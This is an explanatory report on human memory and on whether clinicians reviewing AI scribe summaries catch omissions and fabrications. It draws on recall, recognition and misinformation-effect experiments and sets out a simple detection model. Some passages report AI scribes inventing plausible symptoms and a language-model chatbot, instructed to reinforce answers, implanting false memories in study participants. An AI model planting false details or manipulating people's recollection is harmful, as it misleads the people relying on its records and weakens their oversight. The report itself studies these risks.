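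The 49% average is far above the 13% to 18% in *MEMCONS* after the same delay, so people probably retain important content better than chat. But about half of the important items didn't come to mind unprompted, and a summary that omits an item gives no direct prompt for it. Recall also varied widely between patients. Those with a college degree recalled 65% of the items freely and accurately, compared with 38% for those who had not finished high school. Patients also did worse when there was more to remember and when the clinician did more of the talking.

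Other studies found that patients remembered less. In *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, a randomised trial, patients leaving an emergency department could immediately recall 27.8% of what the physician had just told them. *Talking about treatment benefits, harms, and what matters to patients*, a study of radiotherapy consultations, found that clinicians named a median of eight side effects and patients recalled a median of two. Lists of unfamiliar risks are hard to remember, and these patients were also dealing with cancer.

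A doctor may remember considerably more of an appointment than her patient does. She knows the vocabulary, has a framework for the facts, and can tell which ones matter. But she may see many similar patients in a day, while the patient has only one appointment to remember.

Studies of professionals are beginning to appear, but they don't settle how much they remember. In *Therapist memory for treatment contents* (Callaway, Milner and colleagues, 2026), 19 therapists had ten minutes after certain sessions to write down the points they considered important for the patient to remember. Coders counted the points and checked that they were consistent with cognitive therapy. This gives a number of points rather than a share of what came up in the session, so it can't be compared with the 49% for patients.

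### How far a reviewer can trust what she remembers

Accuracy is much higher than completeness in nearly all of this research. In the 2024 study, people who had taken part in the conversation were 95.8% accurate and the chess players were 92.5% accurate, although the chess players recalled only about half as much. Participants also named the right speaker for about 96% of the ideas they recalled correctly. The mothers got the gist right in 88% of what they recalled three or four days later.

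The same holds for events other than conversations. *The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020) tested younger and older adults' memory of real experiences whose details the researchers could verify, after delays of days to years. People recalled less with age and time, and at best about 25% of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science. But 93% to 95% of the details they did recall were correct, regardless of age or delay. Memory scientists and other academics had expected much lower accuracy.

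If a doctor clearly remembers that the patient mentioned the cost of his tablets, he probably did, and she should add it to the note. There is still a real risk that she is wrong. TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory* reports that 76% of participants in the same research made at least one error, so a reviewer who adds many details from memory will probably add a wrong one eventually.

When Brown-Schmidt and colleagues calculated their high accuracy figures for conversation, they also excluded commentary and extrapolation, such as participants' thoughts at the time or conclusions they drew from the conversation. This material made up about 15% of what people wrote, and only 81% of everything they wrote was accurate recall of something in the conversation. Excluding a remark like "I immediately jumped at that" from a memory score makes sense, but a reviewer can also mistake her own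 conclusion for something the patient told her.

Ross and Sicoly found that only 56% of the statements their participants attributed to a partner were accurate. The most frequent errors were inferences nobody had stated and information the participant had read before the conversation. Doctors often read a patient's chart before a visit, so they may also misremember information from the chart as something the patient said.

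Free recall also makes memory look more accurate, because people can leave out whatever they are unsure about. In *How accurate is our memory?*, Diamond cautions that the 93% to 95% figure applies when there is no misinformation, no similar event to confuse with the real one and no leading question. A doctor reviewing a draft summary at the end of a clinic has seen several similar patients, and the draft may itself contain misinformation.

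### When people check an altered transcript

After the free recall test, Bruck and colleagues also gave the mothers a task that resembles a review. Each mother read 20 passages from the transcript of her own interview and marked anything wrong, missing or added. Five passages were unchanged. In another five, the researchers had changed the meaning by altering central points, not details such as the colour of a crayon. For instance, they made a child who had not watched a film say that he had watched one about Santa Claus.

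The other ten passages kept the gist but changed how the conversation had gone. Most either swapped the speakers or changed whether the child seemed to have said something spontaneously or in answer to repeated questions. The table gives the share of each kind of passage that the mothers marked as wrong, and the share where they could also say what was wrong.

| Passage | Marked as wrong | Problem correctly identified |
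|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27% | – |
| Meaning changed | 64% | 48% |
| Course of the conversation changed | 38% | 25% |

The mothers noticed almost two thirds of the changes in meaning and 38% of the changes in how the conversation had gone. They also objected to more than a quarter of the correct passages, so 38% is not much better than guessing. People remember the gist of a conversation longer than its form, including its exact wording, and this matters for reframing.

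In some ways, these results may overstate how well an ordinary reviewer would do. The researchers told the mothers that some passages contained deliberate changes, and three quarters did. A doctor who has approved a hundred good notes has less reason to be suspicious. The mothers also read a turn-by-turn transcript of their own exchanges, while a summary condenses them and gives a reader fewer chances to notice that something sounds wrong. But the mothers had waited three or four days, much longer than most clinicians wait.

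Half of the mothers had known before the interview that they would have to remember it, and they did no better than the others on any measure. In other research that Bruck and colleagues cite, one experiment found that a warning improved free recall and another found no benefit. Telling clinicians at the start of a visit that they will have to check a summary may therefore not make much difference.

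Mothers who had freely recalled more details about the play session also noticed more of the changes in meaning (a correlation of 0.49), but not more of the changes to the course of the conversation. Both results are tentative because there were only 24 mothers, but they suggest that a person who can retell a conversation well won't necessarily notice every kind of error in a written account of it.

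Some of the changes were close to omissions, because the researchers had cut the mother's repeated questions so that the child seemed to have volunteered the information. In other passages, they had added questions. Although many of the missing words were their own, the mothers noticed about 31% of these changes, hardly more than the 27% of unchanged passages that they wrongly marked as changed.

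## Why might a missing fact be harder to notice than a false one?

The main reason to expect reviewers to miss more omissions than fabrications is that they have to recall a missing fact but only have to recognise a false statement. Experiments with texts and pictures partly support this, but much depends on the error, and a believable fabrication can be harder to catch than the omission of an important fact.

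### The argument step by step

Biro and colleagues offer the argument as a hypothesis, and O´Kane and colleagues repeat it just as cautiously in their review. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A fabrication is a line of text. Reading it prompts the reviewer to ask whether the subject came up, which is a recognition task.
2. An omission has no line of text, so the reviewer has to recall the missing fact on her own.
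3. Recognition is usually easier than free recall.
4. Recalling the fact isn't enough. The reviewer also has to notice that the summary lacks it and decide that it is important enough to add.

The third step is fairly well supported. For instance, patients in the study by Laws and colleagues recalled many of the points they had not mentioned on their own once they were prompted.

The second step is somewhat overstated, because the rest of the summary can jog the reviewer's memory. If the note lists a patient's tablets, the doctor may remember that the patient skips one. She gets less help if the note leaves out medication altogether.

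The first step is the weakest, because a reviewer who wants to remove a fabrication has to be sure that the patient never said it, which is a different task from recognising something he did say.

### A simple model of detection

The argument can be written as two products:

*Chance of catching a fabrication = attention × correct rejection*

*Chance of catching an omission = attention × unprompted recall × noticing the gap × judging it worth restoring*

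Attention is the chance that the reviewer reads the relevant part of the summary carefully. Correct rejection is the chance that she reads a fabricated line and concludes it is false. To correct an omission, she has to remember the fact unprompted, notice that it is missing from the summary, and think it matters enough to put back.

The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for reviewers of AI summaries. The two recall values are close to what people recalled after about a week in the studies described earlier, with 0.15 for everything in a casual conversation and 0.5 for the key points of a medical visit.

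| Error | Calculation | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Omission of an ordinary fact | 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.09 |
| Omission of an important fact | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.29 |

With these values, the reviewer catches more than half of the fabrications, fewer than a third of the important omissions and about one in eleven ordinary omissions. She would have to recall 97% of the missing facts to catch omissions as often as fabrications, because she can still fail at the two later steps.

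In the model, reading more carefully also helps much more with fabrications than with omissions. If the reviewer's attention rises from 0.8 to a perfect 1.0, she catches 70 fabrications in a hundred instead of 56, but only about 11 ordinary omissions in a hundred instead of 9. Telling clinicians to read their drafts thoroughly may therefore reduce fabrications in the record but barely reduce omissions.

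This model is crude, because multiplying the numbers is correct only if each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. Doctors tend to remember what they consider important, so if a doctor recalls a missing fact, the chance that she thinks it worth restoring may be well above 0.8.

Using the same value for attention in both products also overestimates the reviewer's chance of catching an important omission, because she can read every line closely without asking what else the patient told her. If she asks this for only 30% of the summary, that chance falls from 0.29 to 0.11.

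### Fabrications that sound right

The value of 0.7 for correct rejection assumes that the reviewer can usually tell when nobody said something. But she has forgotten most of the conversation, so she won't remember many of the true statements either.

In the experiment by Bruck and colleagues, mothers objected to 64% of the passages with a changed meaning and 27% of the unchanged ones. Suppose a doctor reviews a summary with 20 correct lines and one fabricated line, and objects at the same rates. On average she will challenge five or six correct lines, and only about one in nine of her objections will be justified. The mothers expected errors, but a working doctor would soon learn to accept lines she was unsure about, and would then miss more fabrications.

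People sometimes know that something didn't happen. Strack and Bless (1994), in *Memory for Nonoccurrences*, propose that people can infer this when an event seems memorable but they have no clear recollection of it. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (2025) gives an example from research by Brown and colleagues, who asked people to memorise lists of names. People were especially confident when recalling whether their own name had been on the list, even when it had not, because they knew they would have remembered it.

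If this is how reviewers reject false statements, they should catch strange fabrications and miss bland ones. A doctor would surely remember a patient who had been struck by lightning. But she may ask about chest pain ten times a day, so if she reads "denies chest pain" and doesn't remember asking this patient, she can infer very little from that.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In two experiments, Ghetti (2003, *Memory for nonoccurrences*) found that how well people rejected false items depended on how salient the items were. But *Metacognition and Memory for Nonoccurrence* (1999) reports four experiments that found no support for the theory. How salient people considered an item did not predict whether they rejected it, and instructions meant to change their reasoning made no difference.

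There is other evidence that people have trouble recognizing when a typical event was absent from a text, whatever the mechanism. *Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts* (Maki, 1989) describes research by Graesser and colleagues, who had people read about routine activities such as eating at a restaurant. Afterwards, people could not tell whether the text had contained highly typical actions, such as "Jack ordered his meal", and often believed they had read such actions when they had not. They did fairly well with less typical actions, such as Jack buying some mints.

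A medical visit has a routine too, and AI scribes can invent things that fit it. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) reports that the tools could invent plausible diagnoses or symptoms that nobody had discussed. If a reviewer rejects only 30% of these, her chance of catching one is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, slightly below the 0.29 for an important omission. A false fact can therefore be harder to notice than a missing one, the reverse of the predicted order.

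Some plausible-looking fabrications are still easy to reject because the reviewer knows something about the visit that rules them out. Fox and colleagues, for example, found physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls. A doctor who remembers that a visit took place by phone can reject such an examination even if she remembers nothing that was said.

### Omissions a reader can notice without remembering

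One note in the audit by Fox and colleagues included a prescription but no allergy status. A doctor could notice that omission without remembering the visit. For expected items like this, knowledge of the format replaces recall in the model. If the reviewer always knows that the item belongs there, her chance of catching the omission is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.58, about the same as for a fabrication. Omissions are therefore harder to notice mainly when the missing fact is particular to one conversation.

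However, noticing the gap doesn't tell the doctor what belongs in it. She can look up the patient's allergies or ask him again. If she relies on memory, she may fill in "no known allergies" because most of her patients say that, and so replace an omission with a fabrication.

Many omissions also don't leave an obvious gap. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the tools most often left out normal findings, symptoms that patients reported, and psychosocial context such as stress or worries, even when the summary was otherwise detailed. A reviewer might notice that a normal blood pressure reading is missing because she expects one, but she may not notice that a patient's money worries are missing, because notes rarely have a place for them.

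People often fail to consider what a list lacks, even when they would expect the missing items to be there. Psychologists call this omission neglect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and to estimate how many were caused by each of several problems. Some people saw six problems, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and a category for "all other problems". Others saw only three problems and the same catch-all category.

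People with the shorter list should have put the three missing problems under "all other problems". Instead, they attributed more of the failures to the three problems they could see. The abstract of *Fault trees*, the paper reporting this work, describes people as "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. Most people presumably know that a car can have a flat battery, but they may not think of it when it isn't on the list.

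Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, found that missing information can also affect what people consider important. In one experiment, 98 business students read three positive statements about a car, such as one about its reliability, then divided 100 percentage points between features according to how much each mattered when judging a car. One group rated only the three features in the description, plus "all other attributes", and gave the three features 80.8% of the weight. The other group rated nine features, including the same three, plus a category for everything else. That group gave the three features only 34.7% of the weight and rated the car much less favourably (0.31 on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 1.65).

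In another of their experiments, 171 students had 90 seconds to read four comments describing a bicycle. The researchers then took the description away and asked which features matter most in a bicycle. On average, the students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of four others that appeared only in a different description. The 18 students who knew the most about bicycles listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference too small to rule out chance.

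These tasks are quite different from reviewing a summary. The participants judged a product or estimated causes, while a reviewer has to compare a text with a conversation. The participants had also never received the missing information, whereas the doctor heard about the skipped tablet. The results are most relevant to the last step in the model, judging whether a fact is worth restoring. A note that covers only the inner ear may make the cost of the tablets seem irrelevant, even to a doctor who remembers it.

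Doctors also know far more about medical notes than most students know about bicycles, so they may be less affected. But the evidence that knowledge helps comes from only 18 knowledgeable students, and a social worker reviewing a summary in an unfamiliar format would be less protected.

### Experiments with added and deleted details

Other experiments come closer to the reviewer's task because people compare something in front of them with their memory of an earlier version. Agostinelli, Sherman, Fazio and Hearst (1986), whose work Maki describes, showed people line drawings of objects, then showed them the drawings again, some with a feature added or deleted, such as the bumper of a car. People were better at noticing additions than deletions. With more viewings of the original drawings, they got better at recognising unchanged drawings and noticing additions, but not at noticing deletions.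 After six viewings, they were still only guessing about deletions.

A bumper is a small detail of a drawing, but someone who has seen the drawing six times has had much more exposure to it than anyone gets to a single remark. The result suggests that even after repeated exposure to the original, people may not notice an omission if the later version looks normal without the missing part.

Maki tested whether the same happens with text. She had 32 students read six accounts of everyday activities, such as preparing a meal at home, with 24 actions in each. Half the actions were general ("She poured the beverages") and half included a detail ("She poured the milk"). Some details were unusual ("She poured the champagne"). The students then saw the actions again and judged whether each was the same or different. Maki had changed half of them, either by adding a detail to a general sentence or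 by removing one from a detailed sentence. Half the students took the test after a ten-minute filler task and half took it a week later.

| Time of test | Added details missed | Deleted details missed |
|---|---|---|
| After ten minutes | 15% | 39% |
| After a week | 28% | 66% |

The students missed more than twice as many deletions as additions at both delays. After a week they could no longer detect deletions. They marked 34% of the sentences with a deleted detail as changed, but also 39% of the detailed sentences that had not changed.

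Students missed unusual additions only 12% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for expected ones, which fits the idea that plausible fabrications are harder to catch. Deleted details, however, were no easier to notice when they were unusual. A student who had read about the champagne was no more likely to notice its absence than one who had read about the milk. A reviewer may therefore overlook even an odd detail that a summary leaves out, although an odd detail isn't necessarily an important one.

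### Is recall the whole explanation?

If people miss deletions only because they don't recall the missing detail, they should do equally well with both kinds of change when they can see the detail. In a second experiment, Maki showed another 32 students the general and detailed versions of each sentence side by side and asked which one they had read.

| Time of test | Right choice when the original was general | Right choice when the original had a detail |
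|---|---|---|
| After ten minutes | 88–95% | 76–85% |
| After a week | 71–84% | 52–55% |

The lower figure in each range is for expected details and the higher one for unusual details. The students still did worse when the original had contained a detail, although they no longer had to recall it. After a week, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a standard measure of how well people tell old from new, the gap between the two kinds of sentence shrank from 1.40 in the first experiment to 1.03 in the second, so failure to recall the detail can explain only part of the difference.

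Maki suggests that students may have judged whether a sentence was true instead of whether it matched what they had read. If a woman poured milk, it is also true that she poured a beverage. If the original only mentions beverages, "She poured the champagne" is probably false. Maki also considers whether reading about the milk made the general idea of pouring a drink familiar too. Her experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

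Both explanations suggest that a reviewer will have trouble noticing omissions. Suppose the note on the dizzy patient contains the line "Medication discussed" but doesn't mention that he skips his evening tablet. The line is true and familiar, so a doctor who checks whether each statement is correct will approve it. She could miss the omission even if she would have remembered the skipped tablet immediately when asked.

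The 0.9 probability of noticing the gap may thus be too high when a summary mentions a topic but leaves out what was said about it. If the probability is only 0.6, the chance of catching the omission of an important fact falls from 0.29 to 0.19.

Maki's experiment is the closest of these to reviewing a summary, but the students read about strangers, and people probably remember their own conversations better. The students also knew to expect additions and deletions and had seen examples of both. Each altered sentence appeared in its original place, which gave them a cue that a doctor doesn't get when a summary leaves out a whole subject.

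The students could also treat any missing detail as a change, while a doctor has to pick out the few harmful omissions among many harmless ones. This probably makes the doctor's task harder.

### When missing things are easier to see

Some experiments found the opposite pattern. In a second experiment, Agostinelli and colleagues told people what the test would involve, showed them only one object and tested them almost immediately. These people generally noticed features deleted from the drawing more often than features added to it.

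The researchers had predicted this by considering which picture people start from. People normally start from the picture in front of them and ask whether its parts are familiar, so they never get to a part that isn't there. When the original is still fresh in their minds and they know what is coming, they can start from it instead and look for each of its parts in the new picture. A doctor who opens a finished draft at the end of a clinic is much closer to the first situation.

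Mondy and Coltheart (2000), in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes*, also found an advantage for deletions. People looked at successive views of photographed scenes and had to identify what had changed. They identified deleted objects more often than added ones, but this advantage disappeared if the scene still contained an object identical to the deleted one.

People in this experiment compared one view with the next, so they had far less time to forget than any reviewer of a conversation. The finding about unique objects may still apply to summaries. If a patient described several side effects and the summary left one out, the others could make the list look complete. But this is an analogy from photographs, and nobody seems to have tested it with summaries.

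### Learning from what is absent

Animals and people also find it harder to learn from the absence of something than from its presence, a pattern psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Rassin (2023), in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, describes a study by Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) in which people saw cards with four symbols, guessed whether each card was "good", and learned after each guess whether they were right. People needed 17.8 cards on average to discover the rule when good cards were the ones with a triangle, and 62.9 when good cards were the ones without it.

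Similar results with pigeons go back to the 1960s, but in most of those experiments the feature was also absent during the pauses between trials, when the birds never got food. This made its absence a less reliable signal. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, removed the pauses. For some pigeons, food became available when a small white square appeared on a green key, and for others when the square disappeared. In one comparison with seven birds in each group, all seven in the appearance group were responding reliably to the signal by the fourth day, compared with only one in the disappearance group. Absence therefore seems to be a weaker signal even without the pauses.

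Rassin lists the difference between recognition and recall as one possible explanation, but says nobody has tested any of the explanations he lists. Biro and colleagues apply the same idea to AI scribes. The effect is much weaker in Rassin's own data. He gave 82 students ten puzzles, five that depended on a symbol being present and five that depended on one being absent. On average, they solved 2.93 of the puzzles with a present symbol and 2.52 of those with an absent one. 40% of the students did better with present symbols, 40% did equally well on both, and 20% did better with absent symbols.

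Discovering a rule from cards is very different from checking a text against memory, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often a reviewer will miss an omission in a single summary. They may be better evidence of how she learns, over several months, which errors a tool tends to make. If the tool often adds "denies chest pain" to notes, she can connect the error with a phrase she keeps seeing. She may take much longer to discover that it tends to leave out patients' money worries, because no phrase in the notes marks the omission.

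A warning may help. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014), Rassin found that the effect shrank when he told people that the solution might depend on something being absent. So a reviewer may start looking for omissions sooner if a colleague tells her what the tool tends to leave out than if she has to work it out from her own notes.

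## Does reading the summary change what the reviewer remembers?

Reading a summary probably changes the reviewer's memory, which was fixed in the previous section's model. Seeing part of some material can make the rest harder to recall, and so can hearing someone retell part of a shared experience. People can also come to remember false details they have only read about. An incomplete summary could therefore make its own omissions harder to notice, and an invented detail could start to feel like a memory.

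The idea that a summary's omissions change what the reviewer remembers is an inference from experiments on other tasks. Nobody seems to have tested it with people checking summaries of their own conversations. The evidence on false details is more direct, because several recent experiments used AI-written text.

### Seeing part of a list

Psychologists have studied part-list cueing since an experiment by Slamecka (1968). People study a list of words and later try to recall it. Some see a random selection of the words again and have to recall the rest, while others get no help. In their review *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, Lehmer and Bäuml (2018) explain that people who see these reminders often recall fewer of the remaining words. Researchers first dismissed this as a quirk of the procedure, but according to *Self-paced part-list cuing* it has proved very robust over five decades.

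In the earlier example, the note reminds the doctor of the dizziness and the inner ear but leaves out the tablet that the patient skips because of its cost. If part-list cueing applies, the doctor is less likely to remember the tablet than if she had started with a blank page.

Lehmer and Bäuml discuss three explanations. The words on the page may keep coming to mind and block the others. Reading the words on the page may make people silently retrieve them, which suppresses the rest. Or people may have their own order for recalling the material, which the words on the page disrupt.

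Why reminders lower recall seems to depend on how people learned the list. In one set of experiments, researchers took the reminders away and tested people again. Recall recovered if people had linked the words together while studying, which fits the idea that reminders disrupt the order in which people recall words. But it stayed low if they had formed few links, which fits the idea that reminders suppress memory of the other words. A conversation is usually more like the linked list, since one remark leads to the next, so a doctor might recover the lost details once she puts the note aside.

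The effect also occurs when people only have to recognise the remaining words. *Part-List Cues Hinder Familiarity but Not Recollection in Item Recognition* reports that the reminders weakened the vague feeling of having seen a word before, but not specific memories of it. So a doctor who vividly remembers the patient explaining that he can't afford the tablets may be less affected than one who only has a sense that money came up.

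Reminders help recall under some conditions. Bäuml and Schlichting, whose work Lehmer and Bäuml describe, found that reminders lowered recall after a few minutes but raised it after 48 hours. In another experiment, after studying the first of two lists, people did either a neutral counting task or an imagination task meant to change their state of mind. Reminders reduced recall of the first list after the counting task and improved it after the imagination task. This is probably because reminders help people mentally return to the original situation when they have lost touch with it. But for lists that people had linked together, reminders that stayed in view made no difference after a long delay.

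This suggests that the effect on a doctor depends on when she reads the draft. A minute after the visit, when the conversation is still fresh, the draft may interfere with her own recall. After she has seen several other patients, it may do no harm or even help. That isn't a good reason to postpone the review, because she would also forget more of the visit while she waited.

A summary also differs from a random selection of words because it has headings. People recall more of a categorised list when they see the category names, so the heading "Medication" might remind the doctor of the skipped tablet even if the text below it doesn't.

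### Hearing part of a shared story

Cuc, Koppel and Hirst (2007) asked a similar question about conversation. Two people each studied words in categories, such as "mouse" and "cow" under "animals". One then recalled some of the words aloud while the other listened. Finally, both tried to recall everything they had studied.

If the speaker mentions the mouse but not the cow, the listener is less likely to recall "cow" than a comparable word from a category the speaker never mentioned. The listener can therefore remember the unmentioned parts of a subject less well than if the subject had never come up. Psychologists call this socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting.

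Stone, Hirst and colleagues have studied how silence about some details in a conversation affects memory. *Memory's Malleability* summarises their explanation that listeners silently retrieve the details a speaker mentions and so suppress related ones the speaker leaves out. Researchers have also found this forgetting in free-flowing conversations and, according to *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, in people's memories of the September 11 attacks.

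*Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to reviewing a summary, because participants read instead of listening. The 28 students studied words in categories before each of three tasks. In one task, they completed half of the words in some categories from memory. In another, they watched a partner's answers appear on a screen and judged whether each word had been on the list. In the third, they studied half of the words again. The table shows how well they later recalled the other half, compared with similar words from categories that the task did not include.

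| Task | Recall of the related words left out |
|---|---|
| Completing words from memory | About 29 percentage points lower |
| Judging a partner's answers | About 16 points lower |
| Studying words again | No reliable difference |

A doctor who skims the draft is most like the students who studied the words again, so skimming may not make her forget anything. If she instead asks whether each line really came up, she is doing much the same as the students who judged their partner's answers, and this careful checking could make related omissions harder to notice.

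However, the experiment can't show whether the forgetting came from judging the words or from having a partner in the same room, which someone reading an AI summary doesn't have. Zhu and Zhang (2021), in *Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?*, cite a study in which the effect disappeared when people heard only a recording. In their own experiment, 31 people listened to a speaker in person and 31 watched one on video, and both groups showed the same amount of forgetting. Other studies they cite found the effect with text and audio, but told listeners to check the speaker's accuracy or pay close attention, which is similar to what reviewers are told.

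The forgetting is also selective and may not last. In *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found it only for words that are common examples of their category. The skipped tablet is an unusual fact about medication, so the reviewer might still remember it. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, a gap of about eight points on the first day had disappeared by the next. If reading a summary causes the same kind of forgetting, it would mainly matter during the review itself.

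### Does an incomplete summary help or hinder recall?

Reading a list of the patient's tablets could help the doctor remember other details about the medication, but the experiments on shared forgetting suggest that it would make those details harder to recall. No experiment shows which effect is stronger for a reviewer.

Patients in the study by Laws and colleagues recalled many more points after a prompt, but the prompts were about the forgotten points themselves. A summary that leaves out the skipped tablet can prompt the reviewer only with related details, so it probably helps recall less.

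The rough model in the previous section put the doctor's chance of catching an important omission at 0.29, assuming she recalls half of the missing facts. If reading the summary lowers her recall to 40%, the chance falls to 0.23, and if it jogs her memory and she recalls 60%, the chance rises to 0.35. These changes in recall are invented for illustration, but even with the favourable one she would still miss about two thirds of the important omissions.

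### False details that become memories

*Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024) describes the three steps that experiments on the **misinformation effect** usually follow. People see an event, often on video. They then get an account of it that contains some false details. Later they take a memory test about the original event, and many report the false details as things they saw.

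Even one word can change what people remember. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which people watched films of car accidents. The researchers asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the films showed none.

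The effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts its average size at 0.735 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who received no misinformation remembered the event better than roughly three quarters of the people who received it. Results varied so much between studies that the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular situation.

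Suppose the doctor reads "denies chest pain", doesn't remember asking about it, and approves the line anyway. A week later, a colleague asks her whether the patient had chest pain. The doctor may sincerely remember him saying no, even though her memory comes from the note.

In this example, the misinformation effect made her less likely to catch the fabrication later, but it didn't cause her to miss it initially, because she had already approved the note. If someone questions the record after the hospital has deleted the recording, her memory may agree with the note only because she has read it.

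Loftus and colleagues write that people are more vulnerable to misinformation when it comes long after the event, because they are then less likely to notice that the two conflict. Repetition also makes people more vulnerable. In one experiment, people accepted false details more often after encountering them three times than after just once. A doctor could see the same false line in the draft, in a referral letter and again before the patient's next visit.

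People also find a false detail harder to resist when it comes from a similar event they witnessed than when it is entirely new. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, found this in data from 298 people who watched four videos of similar surveillance missions and then heard another person's account of the first one. The account contained some false details from the other three videos and some that were new. A doctor who sees several dizzy patients in one morning may have the same problem if the note gives one patient a symptom that another described.

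Reading a summary can improve memory too. Loftus and colleagues point out that accurate information received after an event can make people's reports of it more accurate. Most statements in AI medical notes seem to be accurate, so a doctor who reads the note may well remember more of the visit correctly overall, but she could also come to remember any false details in it as true.

### Experiments with AI-written text

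Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to the memory test. The other three first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question mentioned the car the robbers arrived in, although they had come on foot. Of these three groups, one answered on a form, one answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and one answered a chatbot that used a language model. The table shows the share of the five false details that people remembered as true.

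| Group | Same day | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The language model produced more than three times as many false memories on the same day as no questioning at all. But the researchers had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so when someone accepted a false detail, it praised them and elaborated on the detail. A summary doesn't respond to the reader, so the form is probably a better comparison. The form doubled the rate of false memories on the same day, and the gap was still about nine points a week later.

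*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries directly. In the study, 180 people read an article, for instance about shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of it, and others discussed it with a chatbot. The AI was accurate in two of these four groups and mixed in false information in the other two. A fifth group did neither activity. Everyone then answered questions about what the article contained.

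In the experiment reported in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), the misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. The misleading summary produced slightly more than the accurate summary or no summary, but this difference could have been due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People also took the test while the article was still fresh in their minds, which should have made false statements easier to reject.

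A larger experiment did find that a written AI report can distort memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report about it that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors significantly impaired readers' memory of the incident and influenced how they viewed it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

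Of these experiments, this one is closest to a reviewer's situation, because the written record came a realistic time after the original information. But the participants had only read about the incident. A doctor who spoke to the patient may have a stronger memory, and she also knows what she usually asks.

The researchers tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body camera footage. The journal abstract describes them as largely effective, but a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), describes the protection as partial. Reviewers are supposed to look for errors anyway, so a conscientious one is probably less at risk than someone who reads the summary only for information.

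Editing a draft may create a different problem, because the reviewer has to remember which parts were hers. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at remembering where an idea or sentence had come from if they had used AI. They did worst when they had used it for only the idea or only the sentence. A doctor who corrects an AI draft produces a similar mixture, and may later be unsure whether a detail came from her memory or from the software.

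People may also turn to AI to fill gaps in their memory. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second video of a robbery and then wrote a witness statement with the help of GPT, OpenAI's language model. Some people using the standard version asked it for details they might have left out. Among all users of that version, those who felt they understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust what the model wrote. Everyone used AI, so the study can't show whether they would have remembered the robbery better without it.

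### Can a warning protect the reviewer?

Warnings reduce the misinformation effect, though not reliably. Blank and Launay, in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 studies in which people received a warning after the misinformation. According to Higham (2017), the warnings cut the effect to less than half its usual size on average, but they eliminated it in some studies and left a robust effect in others.

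Loftus and colleagues report that warnings about particular details work much better than general ones. They also report that warnings given before the misinformation help in the short term but lose their effect after long delays. Smołka and Rubínová gave half of their participants a general warning that other people's reports can contain mistakes. The warning reduced errors when participants chose from a list of answers, but not when they had to recall the answer themselves.

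A standard notice that AI-generated text may contain errors is also a general warning. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found that such a disclaimer did not reduce a misleading AI article's influence on people's reasoning, but correcting the false information did. The study measured reasoning instead of memory, but it gives little reason to expect that a notice above every draft would help doctors much. A warning that the tool often adds "denies chest pain" would probably help more.

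Warnings can also make people reject true details, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. Smołka and Rubínová describe earlier experiments in which warned participants rejected some correct details because the suspect account had mentioned them. For a reviewer, this would mean more false alarms, such as deleting a symptom that the patient did report.

These experiments tested whether people could resist false details. A warning that makes the doctor distrust what she reads may not remind her of the skipped tablet. Recalling the visit before opening the draft might help with both false details and omissions, because she could compare the draft with her own account.

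## Do reviewers notice when the meaning has been shifted?

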